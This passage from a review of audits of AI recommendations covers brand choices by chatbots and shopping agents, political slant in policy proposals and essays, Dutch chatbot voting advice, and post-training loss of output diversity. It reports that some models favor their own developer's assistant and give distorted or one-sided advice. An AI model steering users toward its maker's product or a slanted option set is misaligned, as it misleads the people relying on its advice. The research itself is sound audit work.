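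Because the comparison stayed within computing, general enthusiasm for technology cannot explain the result. The size of the excess is less certain, with a confidence interval from 13% to 46%. In 209 of the 608 records, the program had no graduates, so the researchers added one to every estimate and every true number before taking ratios. A guess of one graduate therefore counts as twice the right answer when the true number is zero. Among programs with a record from the year before, the excess was 14.6%.

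All eleven models overrated AI in both experiments, which makes it less likely that AI topped the lists only because of how the prompts were worded. The experiments do not test whether models recommend AI because they overrate the field.

### Naming one brand and picking another

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compared each model's answers to different questions about brands. It asked 102 models to name, choose or recommend a brand in 42 kinds of product and service, from soda to cloud providers. In a longer version, the models gave a recommendation and then answered "Which one would you pick?" The table shows how the models' other answers differed from the brands they named.

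| Question | Answers matching the brand the model usually names | Categories, out of 42, in which the most common brand changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 89% | – |
| Choose | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend, then pick | 31% | 26 |

When asked to name a brand, the models mostly gave the market leader, but when asked to pick one, they mostly chose a brand with a specialist following. They named Nike but picked Brooks for running shoes, and they switched from Chrome to Firefox, from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from WhatsApp to Signal. They also agreed on the brands they picked. The most common answer made up 76% of replies when models named a brand, and between 60% and 69% for the other three questions. An unexpected answer like Brooks therefore usually doesn't mean that the model considered the individual runner, as with "durian" in the census of one-word answers.

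The longer version also shows that the order of a list is a poor guide to what a model would pick from it. The brand that the model usually names appeared in 83% of the lists. It came first in 60% of those lists, but the model then picked it in only 37% of them, not much more than the 30% expected from a random draw. A shopper who takes the first brand listed will therefore often end up with a different one than a shopper who asks the model to pick.

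Parikh found that models favor their own developer's AI assistant. When asked for an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. This favoritism did not extend to other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did, which does not fit a general policy of promoting whatever the developer sells. The results do not show whether a model that recommends itself is pursuing an aim. Parikh tested Claude models and also used one, Claude Opus 5.5, to help run the tests, build the analysis and draft the text.

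The picks were fairly stable. When 14 of the models answered two rewordings of the recommendation request, the most common brand stayed the same in 34 to 36 of 39 categories. Claude Opus 5.5 was also given access to web search, which could have changed its picks, but it did not search for any of the 42 categories.

However, the requests were very short, included no information about the user, and had no correct answer. Brooks may be a better choice than Nike for most runners, in which case the models' shared shift toward it would be good advice. The audit shows that the models have similar preferences, which Parikh traces to a late stage of training, but not that these preferences are bad.

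### Which brands the lists leave out

Assistants' tendency to recommend the same brands affects sales only if shoppers act on the recommendations, and many appear to. *Straight to the Product* (2026) examined days when shoppers visited a product page at a store their assistant had named. On 44% of those days, they viewed a product from the assistant's answer, compared with 1.5% for a matched answer given to somebody else.

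In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose the brands to look for mainly from market data, so they could see which ones the models left out. They asked six models for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise, and sent each request 40 times to each model. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi filled all five places in every one of the 240 lists of drills, so Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared. Five brands also took every place in the cat food lists. The hiking jacket lists never included L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer or REI Co-op.

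A brand's fame did not explain whether the models recommended it. Disney Cruise Line scored higher than Viking on a survey measure of how readily a brand comes to mind, but the models recommended Viking prominently and Disney almost never. The researchers scored each appearance as 1 divided by the brand's rank, and Disney averaged 0.015 over all lists. Since even fifth place scores 0.2, Disney appeared in at most 7.5% of the lists. Google search volume was the best predictor of a brand's score, but this correlation cannot show that searches cause recommendations.

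Unlike in the strategy study, details about the shopper changed the lists. The researchers wrote 20 requests for drills and 20 for hiking jackets from people with particular needs, such as a weekend builder who learns from YouTube. Craftsman then appeared in 35.4% of the drill lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4% of the jacket lists. When the requests used phrases from the brands' own marketing, the rates rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models therefore had information about both brands but seldom listed them in response to an ordinary request. The problem is clearer for L.L.Bean, because one of the requests came from a teacher who wanted a tough, affordable and practical jacket for field trips, which is close to what the company says it sells. The researchers chose these two brands because they had been missing, so the results don't show how often context leads models to list an omitted brand in general.

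*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Żatuchin put 250 questions about five industries to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and the search-based Perplexity, five times each, and measured how often the answers included each of ten brands per industry. In all five industries, the brands' inclusion rates were less unequal than their sizes. The Gini coefficient of the inclusion rates averaged 0.30, on a scale from 0 (all ten brands appear equally often) to 0.9 (only one ever appears). The results hardly changed between February and September 2026.

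Part of this equality comes from the measure. If every answer lists the same five companies, each has an inclusion rate of 100%, even if every buyer chooses the same one. Sales count each purchase once, so they will usually look more concentrated than lists. The ten brands in each industry were also mostly revenue leaders, with some regional challengers, so the study provides little evidence about small companies. For 204 of the 250 questions, 80% or more of the answers included the same brand from the ten. Żatuchin also works for Rankfor.AI, which has a commercial interest in such measurements.

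The main evidence on smaller companies also comes from a business with a stake in the subject. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) work at Unusual, which sells services for making brands visible to AI. For *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, they ran about 37,000 requests through models that could search the web and looked for 533 brands in five tiers of prominence. Every brand in the top two tiers appeared at least once, in the search results or in the answer, but about half of the specialist and regional brands never did. In one setup, a typical leader appeared in 77% of the requests about its industry and a typical regional brand in 3%.

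The 3% figure overstates the problem, because the researchers treated every request about an industry as relevant to all its brands. A company that serves only France would count as missing from an answer about British firms. But this alone does not easily explain why a brand would never appear in answers to 37,000 requests. Together, the studies suggest that models mention a few well-known brands fairly evenly and seldom mention others.

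#### American brands and identical products

The lists may also lean toward one country. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants more than 2,000 questions on ten topics, including hotels, electric cars and running shoes. With GPT-4o's help, they wrote the questions for users with different priorities, such as low prices, health or the environment. The top brand appeared in 70% to 76% of answers across user types. Gemini and GPT markedly favored American companies and places, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced.

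In one example, GPT named three American carriers and two Japanese ones when asked about punctual airlines. That answer would suit a traveler in Chicago better than one in Madrid. The size of the slant depends on whether the answer is compared with the world market or the user's local market, so an audit that gives each user a location would be more informative.

To separate the effect of a brand's name from that of its product, which is hard to do with real brands, *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) compares a well-known brand with a fictional one whose product has identical specifications. The models favored the known brand. Adding claims of clinical trials or user testimonials to the fictional brand's description removed this advantage in 50% to 73% of cases, while sales pressure, such as a warning that stock was running out, did so in only about 10% to 13%. Marketing copy can therefore often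 overcome the preference for established names, at least when the model is given both descriptions, but it can't help a new brand that the model never lists.

### Whether models think of what people recommend

Market data show which brands exist but not which product would have suited a particular person, so Hallak and colleagues used products that people had recommended online in reply to the same requests. When Llama-70B could list up to 40 products, it included at least one of these for 95.5% of laptop requests, 76.6% of car requests and 57.1% of headphone requests.

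Its final recommendations matched a community product much less often, in 27% of cases for laptops, 25% for cars and 22% for headphones. A single recommendation has fewer chances to match than a list of 40. But for laptops, the model could nearly always produce one of the community's choices when asked for enough names, so failure to recall the product can explain very little of the disagreement. Users who want to see those choices may do better to ask for a long list than for the single best product.

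A model that disagrees with the community is not necessarily wrong. Someone who wants a "large and cheap" car has not said which matters more, so the community might suggest a roomier car and the model a cheaper one. Six models compared their own car picks with community alternatives, with each pair shown in both orders. They chose the alternative both times in only 1.9% to 6.5% of cases. Their own picks may have been good, or the models may have repeated the same misjudgment.

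Checking answers against the facts avoids that problem but settles few cases. Hallak and colleagues took 149 car requests with a firm requirement for the transmission or drivetrain and compared 3,129 answers with official records and manufacturers' specifications. They confirmed that 356 answers met the requirement and 34 broke it. Half of the 34 came from the small model Mistral-14B, and none came from GPT-5 or Claude Opus. They could not resolve most of the other 2,739 answers, often because the exact version of the car was unclear, so 34 is a minimum. The study gives no overall rate of bad advice.

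### Letting the model choose

Some assistants make the purchase instead of just advising on it. The user then sees no options, and any slant directly affects the decision. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models shop in a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows. The user gave no particular requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a particular Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. For some products, such as staplers, no model ever bought certain brands.

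A product's position on the page also mattered. All three models favored the top row, but their column preferences differed, and telling a model to ignore position did not significantly help. An earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had favored the bottom row. After Google updated the model, it favored the top row, and sales shifted substantially between products, though neither the products nor their prices had changed. These models are more than a year old, and their preferences have probably changed again, which is a reason to repeat such audits after every update.

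Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested what happens to people's tastes when a model chooses for them. They used data from 1,000 American Facebook users who had followed pages for musicians, newspapers, hobbies and other interests. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that the same person already followed, so it could not pick something the person had no interest in. It tended to choose the more popular page. Its choices were 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than random picks from the same pairs, or 0.08 less distinctive when the model also had a description of the user.

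In a second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogs of 150. An agent running on GPT-5-mini then picked the same number for each of them. When the agent had no information about the person, its picks were more popular than the participants' own by 2.2 standard deviations. This is a large difference, but without that information the agent could hardly avoid choosing much the same titles for everyone.

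A personalized agent received a summary of the participant's past conversations with ChatGPT, which is closer to how an assistant with a memory works. Its choices were more distinctive than the participants' own, by 0.74 standard deviations. The paper's title continues "The Use of AI Agents Reduces the Distinctiveness and Diversity of People's Choices", which is therefore too sweeping. However, the titles this agent chose for any one person were slightly more alike in content than those the person had chosen, but just as widely spread over genres. The generic agent gave each person a more varied set than the person had chosen.

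Agents made less distinctive and less varied choices when they chose titles one at a time instead of all at once, and also when they had a list of the films a person had already picked instead of the general summary. But agents with that list were better at telling people with unusual tastes from people with common ones, which agents with only the summary mostly failed to do.

In the same study, ChatGPT's sorting had little effect when people made the final choice themselves. Participants browsed their catalogs in random order, sorted by ChatGPT for a general audience, or sorted by ChatGPT for them personally. The order did not significantly affect how popular or varied their choices were, apart from a small difference in distinctiveness between the random and personal orders. All 150 titles remained on the page, and people scrolled past ChatGPT's suggestions to find what they liked.

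## Audits of policy recommendations and political text

Political advice is harder to audit than product advice because people who agree on the facts may still want different policies. Researchers seldom have a right answer to compare with the model's, so most measure slant instead. For several years they did this by giving models political questionnaires written for people.

### Why questionnaires are weak evidence

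The most popular questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, consists of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, but cannot stay neutral. Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that gave the Political Compass Test to language models. In 10 of them, the researchers instructed the models to pick one of the test's four answers. Without that instruction, four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only one usable answer in total. In a sample of 100 unusable answers from ten models, 63 gave arguments for both sides. Answers that models produce only when forced to choose are poor evidence of how they would respond to an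 official who asks for ideas.

Small changes in wording also affected the answers. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2, on a scale from −10 to 10. Such shifts were larger than the gap between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's scores on the same test in 2020. Still, both models in this experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, scored on the libertarian left with every wording.

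The researchers then had the two models write about the same statements in blog posts, opinion pieces and other open formats, again with an instruction to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the questionnaire to mostly disagreeing in open writing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model made the opposite switch on any statement, which suggests that the questionnaire format encourages agreement. About two-thirds of the switches that affected GPT-3.5's position on the economic axis moved it to the right.

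*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the compass test. It accepts that a fixed set of answers cannot capture the full range of a model's views, but argues that the test makes large comparisons consistent and workable. It also cites earlier work by Rozado in which models leaned the same way on many different questionnaires. This is a reasonable case for using the test to compare models, but it doesn't help much with option sets, because a questionnaire supplies the proposals and the model only judges them. For example, a model may support a congestion charge when asked about one but never suggest it.

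Forced choices remain common in election research. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) had open models answer "yes", "neutral" or "no" to the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting aid, and told them not to explain their answers. A model equally close to all five parties in parliament would score zero. On average, the smallest models scored 9% to the left of zero and the largest 22%. The newly elected parliament scored 37% to the right, so the models look much further left when compared with the election result than with an even split between parties. Answers also varied with language, as one model answered "neutral" to 21 of the 38 statements in German and to none in English.

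Röttger and colleagues recommended testing models on what users really ask for, varying the wording, and limiting claims to the setting tested. Most of the audits below follow at least part of that advice.

### Asking for policy proposals

Rozado, whose scoring methods are described earlier, published the most direct test of policy recommendations in March 2025. He tested 20 conversational models, six base models, and two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which were further trained on politically one-sided text. A typical prompt asked for ways in which the United States could "refine its policies" on a topic such as immigration, housing or energy. Each model wrote 810 recommendations.

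GPT-4o-mini labeled most of the recommendations from every conversational model as left-leaning. It also labeled most of the base models' recommendations as left-leaning, but the lean was generally weaker. The two tilted models leaned in the directions their names indicate, which shows that the method can detect right-wing proposals.

The vocabulary comparison put the models in the same order. All 20 conversational models used two-word phrases more like Democrats in Congress than like Republicans, and the base models leaned the same way but much less. RightwingGPT favored Republican phrases only slightly, although its recommendations were clearly right-wing. This fits Rozado's suspicion that plain English looks Democratic on this measure.

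Relying on a single model as judge is a more serious weakness. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classify neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognized 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. If GPT-4o-mini makes the same mistakes with policy proposals, Rozado's scores are too far to the left. However, the vocabulary comparison points the same way without using a judge, and its likely flaw has a different cause, so the two measures together are better evidence than either alone.

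They could still share an error that comes from the prompts. Prompting a model to refine a policy makes it hard for the model to answer that the current rules work well. If proposals for change are more often left-wing than proposals to keep current policy, this wording would shift the score to the left. Having American policy experts from both parties answer the same prompts would show how much of the slant comes from the prompts, but the study did not do this.

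The results also come from models that companies have since replaced, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5. They are good evidence that chatbots of that generation mostly proposed left-leaning policies for the United States, but weaker evidence about current chatbots.

### Writing about a given issue

Many people want a chatbot to write about a policy they already have in mind. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1.77 million real user messages to chatbots. The researchers extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 kinds of writing request, from essays and speeches to "a very bad and chaotic rap". They combined every request with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of every issue, which gave 2.49 million prompts.

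Researchers tested eight models from late 2024 on a subset of their prompts. Another model labeled each text as for the issue, against it, or balanced. When checked against human labels, it almost never confused support with opposition. With neutral prompts, each model took the same position in at least half of its texts about a given issue for 70% or more of the issues. For GPT-4o-mini, that position was balanced on 69 issues and one-sided on 111. Some of the one-sided texts were about subjects such as domestic violence, where few people would want balance. But the model also consistently favored cutting carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language, which divide Americans.

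The eight models took nearly the same positions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their positions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged no more than 0.02 for any pair of models. A user who consulted several American models on a tax question would therefore have received much the same slant from each. The clearest exceptions concerned China. Alibaba's Qwen often wrote neutrally about Chinese internet restrictions, while the other models criticized them.

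For 20 issues, the researchers could compare the models with American voters who had given their views on a political website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them. The average distance, out of a possible 2, was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On 10 issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party.

Part of that extremity comes from comparing many texts by one model with the views of many people. If 60% of voters favor a policy and 40% oppose it, the voters score +0.2. A model that always wrote in favor, because most people are in favor, would score +1. It would also look closer to whichever party agreed with the majority. The comparison is therefore good evidence of which voters the models' texts resemble, but it doesn't show that the models hold more radical views than those voters. The voters were volunteers, and the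 researchers do not know whether the 20 issues are typical of American politics.

### The Swedish election of 2026

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, later applied the method to Sweden, which has eight parties in parliament. They tested six models in the weeks before the September 2026 election. They took 97 proposals from three popular Swedish voting aids and added 10 of their own. They combined these 107 issues with 77 writing tasks from IssueBench and three ways of framing the request, which produced 148,302 texts in Swedish. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled each text on a scale from full support to full opposition.

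The table shows the results for neutrally framed requests. The first two columns count the issues on which at least half of a model's texts were balanced or entirely supportive. The other columns show the model's average distance from four of the eight parties, ordered from left to right, where 0 means identical positions and 4 is the maximum.

| Model | Mostly balanced | Mostly pure support | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
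|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the center-left Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, though Grok was practically as close to the center-right Moderates. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. In Chalmers University of Technology's press release on the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says that the models do not support any party and often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

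That reading is plausible, but the study's distance measure makes a result in the middle likely. The voting aids score each party −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every proposal. A model that always writes balanced text scores 0, so it is 1 away from any party with a mild view and 2 away from any party with a strong one, whichever side the party takes. A party with many mild views will therefore look close to a balanced model even if they have nothing else in common. This could explain part of the Social Democrats' lead.

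The "neutral" requests also leaned somewhat toward support. The researchers' example asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok even supported both introducing a third legal gender (average +0.83) and repealing the law that lets people change their legal gender (+0.79). Much of the apparent support may therefore be compliance with the request. The researchers also released the paper before they had finished checking the labels against human judgments.

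The comparison between Grok and the other models is more reliable because all six received the same prompts. Grok scored +1.22 on making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, compared with an average of −0.03 for the others. It scored −0.46 on a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the gender law. Grok took the conservative side by opposing the first of these gender proposals and backing the second, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain both scores. It was also more favorable to deporting dual citizens and imprisoning children than the other models were. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's slant to Elon Musk's stated wish for the model to better reflect his own views, though the study does not test the cause.

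Several differences could explain why Rozado found a clear slant to the left and the Swedish team did not. The models are about two years apart, and Grok, at least, has changed a great deal from the early version that leaned moderately left in Rozado's study. The countries also differ, and a proposal for more generous sick pay may count as left-wing in the United States but ordinary in Sweden. Finally, the Swedish study used the positions of eight parties as its reference distribution, while Rozado used labels of left, center and right.

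For option sets, the most important difference between the studies is that the Swedish researchers supplied the proposals, while Rozado's models had to come up with their own. A model could write a balanced essay on every proposal in a Swedish voting aid and still suggest mostly left-wing ideas when an official asks for some. The Swedish result therefore cannot rule out the kind of slant that Rozado measured. A better test would be to ask the 2026 models for their own proposals for Sweden and compare these with the parties' programs.

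### Positions a model will take on request

A user who notices a slant can ask for the other side. In the Swedish study, the models supported a proposal in 83% to 93% of their texts when the request called it a good idea, and opposed it in 97% to 99% when the request called it a bad idea. The older models in IssueBench also usually followed such instructions, but often added a few points for the side the user had not asked for. The more one-sidedly GPT-4o-mini supported an issue by default, the less often it wrote a purely negative text about it on request.

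Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured the range of positions that a model will express. They borrowed the idea of the *Overton window*, the range of views that a society considers acceptable at a given time. They had 27 models write an essay on each statement of the compass test, first without a role and then as eight extreme personas, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with the statement. The researchers then calculated what share of the compass lay within the range of positions each model expressed.

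The share of the compass that a model covered varied widely and was largely independent of its default position. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67.5% and DeepSeek-R1 only 1.3%. GPT-4o was close to the economic center by default and covered 57%, while GPT-5 mini started far to the left and covered 62.5%. Newer models tended to start further left than older ones but also to cover more of the compass. Most models would not take strongly authoritarian positions, or positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal.

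Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe the narrower models as restrictive, but a model may also cover a small area because it writes balanced essays whatever its role, or because it plays the role badly. The Swedish results suggest that the type of request matters as well. A request to argue against a wealth tax states the position to take, whereas a model playing an authoritarian must first infer what such a person would think of each statement. Few users would ask for an extreme persona, so a model that covers a small area might still give an official a conservative housing plan without difficulty.

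A wide range of available positions also doesn't help users who don't know to ask for them. Gemini 2.0 Flash could argue for positions across most of the political compass, but with no instruction its essays were well to the left.

### Slant as readers judge it

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans, rather than a model, compare the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. The survey did not name the models and collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

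Harrison (2025) reports for Stanford's business school, in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning toward the Democrats. On 18 of the 30 questions, users saw a slant to the left in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but the Democrats' judgments are more informative, since one would not expect them to mistake a neutral answer for a Democratic one.

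The survey and Rozado's study found the same direction of slant but ranked the companies' models differently. Readers in the survey rated Google's models the least slanted and those from Musk's company xAI the second most slanted. Rozado ranked two of Google's Gemini models as the most slanted of 20 and xAI's Grok as the second least. The two studies used different questions and probably different versions of the models. Rozado's ranking also combined the recommendations with three other measures, including how warmly the models wrote about politicians of each party. A ranking from a single audit is therefore a poor basis for choosing a chatbot.

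One answer in the survey shows how an omission can create slant. An Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty because every human life has value. It did not mention the families of victims or whether executions deter crime, and readers judged the answer left-leaning. They could notice these omissions because most Americans have heard both arguments. On an unfamiliar subject, such as how a city should price its parking, readers might see no slant in an answer that left out just as much. Surveys of this kind will therefore tend to miss slant on unfamiliar subjects, where users depend most on the model.

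The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. The answers then acknowledged more uncertainty and gave more room to both sides, and readers found them less slanted and of higher quality. Companies can add such an instruction without retraining a model.

### Chatbots as voting aids

Unlike other political advice, advice on how to vote can have a right answer. If a voter agrees with one party on every issue, an adviser who has asked about those issues should name that party.

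The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice before the national election of October 2025. It compared four well-known chatbots with two established voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which match users' views to the parties' published positions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA (an alliance of greens and social democrats) first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Four other parties almost never came first, even when the user's answers matched their positions exactly.

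Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that 30% of the chatbots' voting advice favoured the PVV and 25% favoured GroenLinks-PvdA. The advice was badly distorted because it steered voters of all kinds toward two poles and hid the parties in between. A single left-right score would barely register this distortion, since the two parties nearly cancel each other out.

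Building a special tool around a chatbot may not be enough to make its voting advice reliable. In 2026 the Dutch government answered parliamentary questions about voting aids that use language models, including one based on Claude. It said that the results remain unreliable even under very strict instructions, and cited a regional broadcaster's report about an aid that recommended parties that were not standing (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

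The data protection authority called on companies to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. It also argued that AI systems that give such advice should meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI. It might be easier to have chatbots send voters to Kieskompas or StemWijzer, whose methods anyone can inspect.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI described its own test of political bias in October 2025. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wordings ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model scores the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and declining to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than the company's earlier models. It also estimated that fewer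 than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. This share is small partly because most conversations aren't about politics, so it is a poor measure of how often political answers are slanted.

Anthropic's November 2025 test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair are for the same kind of help but take opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a policy. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 passed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. All the companies have since released newer models.

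Paired requests measure whether a chatbot serves both sides equally well once the user has picked one, but not which policies it suggests to a user who hasn't. Grok scored high on such a test. In Sweden, a later version of Grok also followed instructions in both directions, but it differed from the other models when users gave no direction. OpenAI's check for one-sided coverage comes closer to measuring what a chatbot suggests without direction, but neither test counts the proposals in an open-ended list.

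Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* quotes Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's reply to a statement from OpenAI about their survey. The researchers accepted that companies are trying to be neutral, but said that users were not yet seeing the results.

### What neutrality should mean

Everyone in this debate wants accurate answers to factual questions, but they disagree about how chatbots should handle questions of value. Rozado argues that chatbots should present the range of views on lawful disputes that divide the population, without taking a side. Hall, who tested the neutral instruction, told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", because some facts and principles matter more than whether an answer seems slanted. A chatbot that always stays neutral could also favor the status quo. Bruinsma and colleagues doubt that anyone could remove all political judgment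 from a model, or that doing so would necessarily be desirable.

Another proposal is to let companies offer chatbots with different political views, so that no company dictates values to everyone. Hall sees the attraction but asks whether it is good for people to have an AI that tells them only what they already believe. Rozado shares this worry about echo chambers. Another drawback is that a conservative official who asked a conservative chatbot for policy options would get a list that suits her values, but she would be less likely to come across a left-wing measure she might have accepted.

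Most of these arguments concern the tone and balance of a text, but a list of options can also be slanted by what it includes. If a chatbot offers ten left-wing housing proposals with two fair objections to each, the list is slanted even though the text is balanced. To make the list neutral, a company would have to choose a reference distribution of political views, and any choice would have critics.

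In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. Hall objected in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had demanded AI "free from ideological bias" without yet explaining how to define or measure such bias, or how to avoid government censorship. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies' contracts in December 2025.

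That same month, Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to address state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI output. The FTC published a draft policy statement on July 1, 2026. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the FTC wrote in the draft that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers. A company that secretly steers a model toward ideological ends could therefore be violating the federal ban on deceiving consumers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The FTC gave Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems as an example of such a state law.

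The draft's main example is a chatbot that distorts its answer to a factual question. A list of policy proposals can lean heavily to one side without containing a false statement, so it is unclear whether the FTC's reasoning would apply to such a list. The draft also concerns "undisclosed ideological objectives", while the audits measure output, and a company may not have intended its chatbot to propose mostly left-wing policies. Disclosure might satisfy the FTC, since it objects that users do not know about the steering, but the lists would still omit the same proposals. The FTC took comments until July 31 and did not say whether or when it would issue a final version.

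## Experiments on training stages: where narrowing and slant arise

The base models in Rozado's study leaned left less than the conversational ones, which suggests that some of the slant arises after a model has learned to continue text. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot can't show which later stage is responsible. Most companies release only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab, has published copies of its OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models from after each training stage, along with much of the training data. Researchers can ask every copy the same question and see after which stage the answers change.

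Both models go through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same request and makes the one labeled better more probable relative to the other. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

A base model does not reliably answer requests, so researchers often have to prompt it differently from later versions, and part of any difference between them may come from the prompt. Each stage also starts from the result of the previous one, so a change during preference optimization may depend on earlier fine-tuning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences? (2026)* addresses the second problem by training models along five different paths, with some stages omitted or reordered. Most of the studies below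 had to use the published sequence of stages unchanged.

### The same stages with different data

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 through post-training: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, math, stories and questions about contested values. They measured variety as the average distance between embeddings of the final answers. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

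| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions went through the same three training stages, so the type of training alone cannot explain why they lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues point to the fine-tuning data. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, while Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources. Think had little variety left by the time preference optimization began.

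Think and Instruct are less directly comparable than they appear in the table, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. Its variety therefore fell from 100% to 38%, rose to 62%, and then fell to 39% and 34%. The rise to 62% is consistent with the idea that broader data preserves variety, but retraining such a uniform model on almost any new data might have increased its variety. The developers also used partly different preference data for the two versions.

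Six other models skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school math problems, compared with 93% for Think. A judge model rated their stories no better than the base model's, but it preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's and Instruct's stories were also much more alike. By an estimate based on embeddings, 16 stories contained the equivalent of 6.9 different ones at the base stage and about 2.6 after the final stage.

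Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained in a coding test, but 83% remained in a test of following instructions. Researchers cannot make this comparison for traffic ideas or opinions, which have no set of correct answers. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on one set of questions about contested values, but the measure cannot show which views disappeared.

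Varied wording can hide this kind of narrowing. Think's stories used a much wider range of phrases than the base model's, but the distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### What the base model already favors

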